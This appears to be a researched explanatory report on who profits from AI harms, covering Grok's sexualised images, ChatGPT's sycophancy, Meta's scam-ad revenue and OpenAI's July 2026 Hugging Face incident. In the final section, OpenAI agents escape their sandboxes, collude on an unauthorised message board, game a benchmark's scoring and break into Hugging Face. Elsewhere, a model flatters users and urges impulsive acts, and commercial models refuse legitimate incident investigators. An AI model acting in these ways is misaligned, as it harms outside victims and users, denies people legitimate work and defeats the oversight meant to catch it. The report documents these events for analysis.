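# Who profits from harms caused by AI: developers, investors and security companies

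## What does it mean to profit from a harm caused by AI?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots to write malicious software, image generators produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have broken into computers. Here, an *incident* means an event in which an AI system, or someone using it, does actual damage or gains unauthorised access. Most incidents cost somebody money, and some also make money for somebody else, such as the company that sold the attacker a subscription or the company that sells the victim better defences afterwards.

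Such gains can weaken a company's incentive to make its products safe. A company that pays for only part of the damage its products do has a weak reason to prevent the rest, and an even weaker one if the damage also brings in money. But a company can profit from a harm it didn't cause, as locksmiths do after a run of burglaries, and it can cause a harm without intending to. An AI company can also lose a lot of money from an incident it causes.

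### The parties

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Cloud companies such as Amazon rent them computing power and resell their models to businesses. Investors own shares in all of these firms. Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks mainly sell protection against computer attacks. Insurers collect premiums and pay some of the losses. The victims may be customers of an AI company or may never have dealt with one. A victim can also be an AI company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

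Another firm often stands between the developer and the person harmed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes the developer of a system from the deployer, who puts it to use, and from the user. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurance company is the deployer and its customers are the users. Each can gain or lose separately when the chatbot does harm.

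One company can also hold several roles. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Both also rent chips to Anthropic, keep a fee when customers buy its model Claude through their clouds, and sell models that compete with Claude. Google is also a security vendor, since it completed a $32 billion purchase of the cloud security company Wiz in March 2026 (SecurityWeek, *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes*, 2026). A serious incident involving Claude could therefore cost Google money as a shareholder and earn it money as a seller of security and of a rival model. Whether Google gained overall would depend on the incident, and an outsider would struggle to work it out from published accounts.

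### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used the example of industrial smoke in 1920. The price that a factory and its customers agree on doesn't include the damage to the neighbours' air, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay for that damage.

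Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses AI to make intimate images of a person without their consent, that person suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

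Computer attacks also fit the definition. Faivre and Cen list three costs of a new model that makes hacking easier: direct losses from attacks, legal burdens, and spending on insurance and stronger defences. They argue that these costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and that developers do not fully count them when deciding what to release and to whom. They also concede that nobody can accurately measure the expected harm before the misuse happens, because it is hard to forecast which abilities criminals will exploit.

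*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks over several rounds, seeing each other's reasoning in between. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and governments. The researchers conclude that incentives are misaligned. The survey measures expert opinion, however, and does not estimate who pays how much after an actual incident.

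### Four routes from harm to money

A developer profits most directly from harm when it earns revenue from the harmful use itself. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot pays the same subscription as a student writing an essay. Faivre and Cen argue that AI firms may benefit from activities that cause social harm, because a powerful model on general release serves both good and malicious purposes. A developer may not know how much of its revenue comes from harmful use, because that revenue is hard to separate from the rest.

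A developer can also profit by spending less on safety while others bear the resulting harm. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic's share sale papers called safety work "resource-intensive", described its returns as unclear, and said the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Anthropic had earlier reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026. That figure alone is not enough to judge whether 6% is too little. Every firm skips some precautions, and the saving is a profit from harm only if the skipped precaution would have prevented more damage than it cost. Taking precautions can also reduce sales. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less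 careful rival.

*Protection revenue* is money earned by selling defence against a danger, or repair of the damage. Security vendors have always depended on it. More recently, frontier developers have begun offering protection against abilities that their own models have. *Futile to resist?*, a September 2026 editorial in Mint, raised the suspicion that this is a "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model. Anthropic had announced a model able to find and exploit software flaws, along with a scheme to help selected companies defend themselves, backed by up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI followed with its own scheme and later a $1 billion pledge. The editorial describes these offers as subsidised, so the developers were at first spending money on them rather than earning it. It raised concerns about the later stage, when customers have built their defences around one supplier and would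 find it costly to switch.

Harm can also raise the value of shares or other assets. If investors expect a wave of attacks to increase demand for security products, a security vendor's share price may rise before it has sold anything extra. Only the part of the rise caused by the harm counts as profit from it. Lichtenberg put Amazon and Google's paper gain on their Anthropic stakes at roughly $260 billion, but that figure reflects everything investors hoped for from Anthropic and doesn't isolate the effect of any danger or incident.

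### A rule for deciding how much safety to buy

The economics of accident law offers a way to put these gains beside the costs. In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a party spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. An accident does damage H. Society does best when the cost of care and the expected damage add up to as little as possible, so it wants the lowest value of

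x + p(x)H

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly this sum, and so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Two changes bring the sum closer to the position of an AI developer. The firm may pay only a fraction of the damage, through court awards, fines or lost sales. Call that fraction s, the *share of harm borne*. It may also gain something from an incident, an amount G. The developer then wants the lowest value of

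x + p(x)(sH − G)

G includes revenue from harmful use, revenue from protection, and any rise in asset values that the firm's managers care about. It excludes savings on safety, which already appear as a lower x. The total for society excludes G because most of G is a transfer. For example, what a bank pays for extra defences after an attack is income to the vendor and an expense to the bank.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to companies that deploy AI agents. It gives the expected social damage from a breach as (1 + e)·p·L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the ratio of outsiders' losses to the firm's. The firm therefore bears 1/(1 + e) of the total harm. If outsiders lose twice as much as the firm, e is 2 and the firm bears a third.

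Several things keep s below one. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award, and such a firm escapes the remainder. Insurers may also pay part of the damages, although Anthropic told investors that it could be sued over harm by its models and that its cover has limits, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In formal models of safety investment such as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a developer may also pass liability on to its business customers through higher fees.

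Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of an incident from 10% to 5%, and an incident would do $100 million of damage. The measure lowers society's expected damage by 5% of $100 million, or $5 million a year, so it is well worth buying for society. Whether it is worth buying for the developer depends on s and G.

| Whose decision | Share of harm borne (s) | Gain from an incident (G) | Net cost of an incident | Expected yearly saving | Worth $2m? |
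|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | – | – | $100m | $5m | Yes |
| Developer | 0.3 | $0 | $30m | $1.5m | No |
| Developer | 0.6 | $0 | $60m | $3m | Yes |
| Developer | 0.6 | $25m | $35m | $1.75m | No |

When s is 0.3, the firm declines the measure even though it gains nothing from incidents, which is an ordinary externality. When s is 0.6, the firm bears $60 million of the damage and accepts the measure. If it also gains $25 million from each incident, it declines again, even though each incident still leaves it $35 million worse off. This can happen without anyone at the firm wanting an incident. Halving the risk is worth $2 million to the firm only if its net loss per incident is at least $40 million, so any gain above $20 million is enough to make it decline. The firm would profit from an incident only if G exceeded $60 million.

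The claim that AI companies come out ahead when their products do harm needs far more evidence than the weaker claim that expected gains make them less cautious. A remedy can leave those gains alone. If the same firm bore the whole $100 million, the measure would save it $3.75 million a year even if it kept the $25 million gain, and the firm would buy the measure.

### Where the rule falls short

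The formula treats G as income that comes from the firm's own incidents, but protection revenue mostly depends on how dangerous the whole industry's models are, which one developer's care may barely change. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* reports that soon after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI produced models that may be even stronger, in the judgment of the British government's AI Security Institute. Companies would probably have needed better defences even if Anthropic had held its model back. Income that a firm would receive whatever it decides doesn't affect its decision, so the developer in the example above would go back to buying the measure. The suspicion is more plausible for choices that could change the danger across the industry, such as lobbying against a rule that binds every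 developer.

Protection also lowers H. The same article describes AI helping defenders as well as attackers, and a tool that finds a *vulnerability* (a software flaw that an attacker can use and a defender can repair) may prevent the attack. High protection revenue can therefore go together with less damage.

An incident at one company can also harm others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has a stake in how careful its rivals are, which it cannot control, and its own carelessness can harm them. The formula counts that harm to rivals only if H includes it.

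A developer may also have aims other than minimising its costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial stake can elect most of its directors. A company that took this duty seriously would act as if s were higher than the law makes it, although the duty does not specify how much weight to give outsiders' interests.

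### Four tests

Claims that somebody profits from AI harm are easier to judge when broken into four questions.

1. **Who gained?** An answer names the party, the route and, where possible, the amount, after subtracting what the same party lost in its other roles.
2. **Did they help cause the harm?** Hoffmann requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the damage before counting a case as AI harm. Even then the contributions differ. The developer of an app built to make fake nude pictures shares its users' purpose, whereas a general chatbot's developer may have supplied a tool that a criminal turned against its intended use.
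3. **Did they know?** Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum that runs from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and reckless disregard to deliberate harm. Outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decision, and she classes doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.
4. **Did the gain change a decision?** This asks what the company would have done had the gain been zero. The developer in the example turned the measure down both when it bore 30% of the damage and gained nothing, and when it bore 60% and gained $25 million. From outside the two refusals look identical, and only in the second did the gain make the difference.

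A security vendor that wins customers after a break-in it did not cause has gained from the attack, and it may have known for years that such attacks were coming. A developer that skips a test to release a model sooner may save money and cause a harm it knew was possible, without expecting to earn anything from the damage.

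## Do developers earn money from harmful uses of their models?

The best figures on income from harmful use come from Meta's advertising business, where AI plays only a part. For chatbots and image generators, the public evidence mostly shows how many people used a product and how often they came back, so the income from that use usually has to be inferred.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began sending it photographs of real women and children and asking it to remove their clothes or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million (41%) were sexualised images of women.

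The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation, made a higher estimate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised and 0.5% seemed to show children, which scales up to roughly 3 million and 23,000 images. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not check whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, so the number made without consent is somewhere below 3 million.

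Image generation on X was at first free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Late on 8 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Daily Herald's *Grok limits image generator after backlash over sexualized AI pictures* reports that one of these replies included a link to buy a subscription. Anyone could still make images for free on Grok's separate app and website.

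Holyrood reported that the British prime minister's office called the paywall insulting to victims and said it merely made the feature a "premium service". 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as an attempt to make money from sexual abuse, and added that people could still use the feature without paying.

The charge is partly fair. From 9 January, someone who wanted Grok to undress a stranger in a reply on X was supposed to pay for it, and X kept the money. But the Center's sample ended that day, so nearly all of its 3 million images date from the free period, when X could gain only attention and perhaps some new subscribers. Charging also deters some people. Subscribers have given X a name and payment details, as Holyrood points out, which makes offenders easier to trace. How much X earned depends on how many people subscribed to make such pictures, which the image counts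 don't measure.

Musk replied publicly that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later X restricted the feature again. Its measures that month included barring edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocking such images where they are illegal. X had officially given up the paid service its critics objected to within about a week, although Engadget reported that the separate app was still generating images that undressed people.

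### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Test users had liked the new version, but it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

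Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, used interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct OpenAI's decision to release a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH. Engineers had built many candidate versions. OpenAI gave the few that scored best on intelligence and safety to a small group of users in an A/B test, which gives different people different versions and compares what they do. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said that it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

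The flattery came partly from how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

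Complaints came immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's account and the journalists' agree that the company launched it because test users had responded well, although some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI wrote that launching it was "the wrong call."

The two accounts differ on what the company knew. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and its release process had no test for it. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about the problem. Either way, the company knew that its own experts were uneasy. Neither account shows that anyone expected this version to hurt people, though the general danger was familiar. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from chatbots that keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it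 was foreseen."

The measure that favoured HH counted return visits. OpenAI told the journalists that it watches returns because they show that people find ChatGPT useful, and most users surely do. But nobody can tell from a daily count whether someone returns because they keep getting good answers or because they can't stop. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

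Compulsive use may not be profitable in itself. On a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who talks to ChatGPT all night brings in no more revenue than one who asks it for a recipe, but uses more computing power. Developers probably gain by keeping subscribers, winning new ones and showing investors a growing audience.

Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which had improved at mathematics, science and coding but was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the standard model with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two with the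 help of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

Some users found the safer version of ChatGPT cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that this version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is the case's strongest evidence that making ChatGPT safer reduced its use and that managers wanted to reverse the loss. That month Altman also announced that customers could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

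OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for everyone, however, and in early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, despite protests from people attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of users, still used it daily, so by then the company was risking little.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Seven more suits, filed in November, allege that the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings and designed it to raise engagement and market share, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court joined twelve cases in one coordinated proceeding. By June the proceeding included at least 18 cases, and Florida had become the first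 state to sue OpenAI.

Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the complaints is that OpenAI deceptively advertised its products as safe when they were not. The states also present the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways of making users dependent.

HH was available for only a few days, so it can explain few of these cases. The suits concern GPT-4o more broadly, beginning with its launch in May 2024. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes the allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a day before Google presented a rival. If the allegation is true, the company gained by spending less time on safety tests.

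OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It attributes the harm, at least in part, to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the coordinated cases, it calls ChatGPT a service. Product liability law traditionally covers only products, so a court that accepted this description could dismiss much of the case, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

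The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge let one suit go ahead, brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit overlapped with a state court case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, or whether OpenAI put usage ahead of safety.

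### Meta's income from scam advertisements

The record is much clearer for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote between 2021 and 2025. They are the best-documented case of a company estimating both what it earned from harmful customers and what regulators might make it pay.

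| Item in Meta's documents | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue from ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 | $16bn (10.1% of the total) |
| Revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | $7bn a year |
| Revenue from scam ads that "present higher legal risk" | $3.5bn every six months |
| Expected penalties over scam ads | up to $1bn |
| Cost of checking every advertiser's identity | about $2bn, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
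| Cost if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' scam losses | up to $9.3bn |

A document from November 2024 states that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeds the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads. It adds that the leadership had decided to act only when regulators were about to force the company to do so. In the earlier formula, G was larger than sH, so by its own estimates Meta gained money even after paying for its part in the harm. The $3.5 billion is revenue, not profit, but showing one more advertisement costs Meta very little.

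Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he did not give another figure. He denied that Meta acts only when forced to, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Some of the documents partly support him. Managers praised staff for reducing scams, and the company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The planned cuts were slow, and Meta considered the lost revenue in setting their pace. According to a 2025 document, an abrupt fall in this income could upset business projections.

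In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps costing more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of what the riskiest scam ads alone brought in over six months. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

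Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Likely fraudsters below that threshold had to bid more to win an advertising slot. This resembles X's paywall, since the higher price drives some offenders away and the company collects it from the rest. Economists since Pigou have favoured taxing harmful activities to discourage them, but the revenue from a tax goes to the state. A company that keeps the money has less reason to set a price high enough to drive every offender away. According to Stone, Meta's tests of the scheme showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

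Reuters' later articles, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, suggest that Meta would have done more to stop scam ads if allowing them had cost it more. In Taiwan, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers. It had declined to do so worldwide, although verification could be introduced in any country in under six weeks, according to the documents. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, but it credits several measures besides verification. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found an immediate drop of up to 29%. Meta's system also showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, which moved some of the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

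A second comparison is Meta's advertising revenue from Chinese companies. Meta estimated that 19% of it, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content aimed at users abroad. A special team halved that share in the second half of 2024. Meta disbanded the team after a change of strategy and what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. But when an employee asked in May 2025 whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a surge of banned ads, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

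AI accounts for only part of this harm. Fraudsters use it to fake celebrity endorsements and forge identity documents, but many scams don't need AI, and Meta's estimates do not separate the two. Meta's own AI also contributes. Its system for choosing ads shows more scams to people who have clicked on one. When Jeff Horwitz of Reuters placed a test ad promising an impossible 10% weekly return, a Meta tool offered him ten AI-generated alternatives, including one that advertised a "proven system" for earning a steady weekly income.

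The penalties may turn out higher than expected. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, and it is seeking the profits from them as well as fines, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. On 3 December the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to deal with such ads, including AI-made impersonations of public figures. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of yearly revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be more than $12 billion. Meta rejects the Commission's finding and calls the Rhode Island suit unfounded.

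Meta has moved towards verifying its advertisers, which it once resisted. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024, and it wants them to supply 90% by the end of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

### Criminals as subscribers

A criminal who uses a chatbot may pay its developer, just as a scammer pays Meta, but the sums are probably far smaller. In an October 2025 misuse report, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including fraudsters and state-backed propagandists. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. Anthropic banned the accounts. Critics dispute how serious some of the reported threats are, but the reports do show that the developers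 turn such customers away once they find them.

Neither report gives the amount that the banned accounts had paid, so the size of this income can only be inferred. If 10,000 criminals each paid $200 a month, they would bring in $24 million a year, about 0.15% of what Meta expected to earn from scams and banned goods in 2024. Many criminals would pay less or nothing, since they can use free accounts, stolen accounts or models that anyone can download. When an AI agent breaks into a company during a developer's own test, no attacker is paying the developer.

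The guess could still be too low, because developers can report only the accounts they have found, and a large fraud operation that pays by the amount of text generated might spend far more than $200. But Meta earns money each time a fraudster pays to reach new victims, whereas an AI developer sells a cheap tool that may produce thousands of messages, so a criminal can gain a great deal from AI while its developer earns almost nothing.

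A developer may have more to gain or lose from how it handles a dangerous user than from the fee that user pays. OpenAI closed an account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Duffy (2026), in *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports one family's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, because a warning might hurt the business and its planned share sale. The allegation about motive remains unproven. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, and OpenAI says it has since improved how it assesses and escalates threats. OpenAI had already given up any revenue from the account by closing it, so the alleged gain would be to the company's reputation and share price.

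### Which revenue depends on the harm?

Revenue depends on a harm if it would disappear without the harm. Most of Meta's income from scam ads depends on harm in this way, because fraudsters buy ads only while enough people fall for them, and they pay for the next ads with the victims' money. Income from a subscription that someone buys to have Grok undress a classmate in a picture also depends on the harm, as does income from a fraudster's chatbot account. An X subscriber who joined for other reasons and once made such a picture would have paid anyway, so X's income from that person doesn't depend on the harm.

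ChatGPT's flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI earned nothing extra when a user broke down, and it now faces lawsuits. But the flattery that endangered some users pleased many others, so reducing it also reduced usage among people it had never hurt. Turley's complaint was about ChatGPT's personality, and making that less flattering affects more of this usage than a remedy aimed only at the harm, such as detecting users in distress.

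Meta had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its 0.15% limit also covered honest advertisements that its systems blocked by mistake. A safety measure can therefore cost a company much more than the company earns from harm.

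## What does an incident cost the developer that caused it?

OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so OpenAI earned no subscription fees from the break-in to offset its costs. Nobody disputes who caused the harm, because OpenAI named its own models as the attackers on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Both facts make the case useful for measuring what share of the harm a developer bears.

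### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from helping hackers, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, but some got out through flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

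The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym, because they had inferred that the platform might hold the answers. They got in using login details exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained some private data and the credentials for several internal systems. People familiar with the matter said the attack took the models hours and would have taken a skilled human a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

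OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

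The agents were supposed to work alone, but the team found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Within four hours they had a trick that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's scoring system didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

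### What OpenAI had already noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and called in the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It published an account of the attack on 16 July but could not name the attacker. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected that case to the Hugging Face intrusion.

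There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders told them they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the shared software service and it failed. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling that response did not understand the significance of the message board. In August OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, opens with that admission.

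Experts disagree about how foreseeable the attack was. Borah (2026) argues in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* that nobody could have predicted this specific behaviour. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the industry knew such escapes could happen and that basic measures would have prevented them, including better sandboxes and people watching the agents. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, so he stands to gain from this view, but OpenAI's timeline supports it. The company could not have known which firm its agents would attack, but it knew by early July that they had escaped their sandboxes more than once. This puts the case closer to negligence than to unforeseeable accident.

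OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions. According to the technical report, this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. Before the attack, the company monitored some of its work this way, but not every test in which models could use tools.

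OpenAI had been spending less on care (a lower x in the earlier formula) while Hugging Face bore part of the risk. This doesn't show that OpenAI left the tests unwatched to save money. Saxe blames haste, saying that staff at the frontier developers work sixty-hour weeks to keep up with rivals. The monitoring may also be less reliable than OpenAI's claim suggests. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* points out that a model doesn't always write down a plan to break the rules.

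### Who paid for the clean-up?

Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees, paid for the investigation and repairs. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and used it to review more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face also had to repair the flaws in its own software, although it would have needed to do that eventually.

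OpenAI helped Hugging Face once it knew of the incident. OpenAI (2026) described a joint investigation and said it had admitted Hugging Face to its restricted-access programme, which gives vetted customers models with fewer refusals for security work. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI to go further by publishing the full record of the agents' activity and providing $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

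Delangue asked for computing power for developers and researchers generally, not cash, so even if OpenAI agreed, it would not be compensating Hugging Face for its losses in the usual sense. In early August he said only that the talks were good. He did not want to sue, partly because a company of Hugging Face's size lacks the resources for a long court fight with a frontier developer, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview. A developer can therefore bear little of the harm even when everyone agrees that it was responsible.

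The incident probably cost OpenAI much more than it cost the victim. OpenAI says its response involved the whole company, outside lawyers and the security vendor CrowdStrike, which was paid for its work. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised part of its network and shut down the research model and related models. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

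| Cost | Who bears it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and investigating the attack | Hugging Face, with later help from OpenAI | Amount unknown |
| Compensation | OpenAI, if it agrees | $100m of computing requested; no agreement announced by early August |
| Lawyers, outside experts and repairs to OpenAI's network | OpenAI | Amount unknown |
| Delayed research | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training; largest run postponed |
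| Extra monitoring | OpenAI | About 20% of the computing power monitored |
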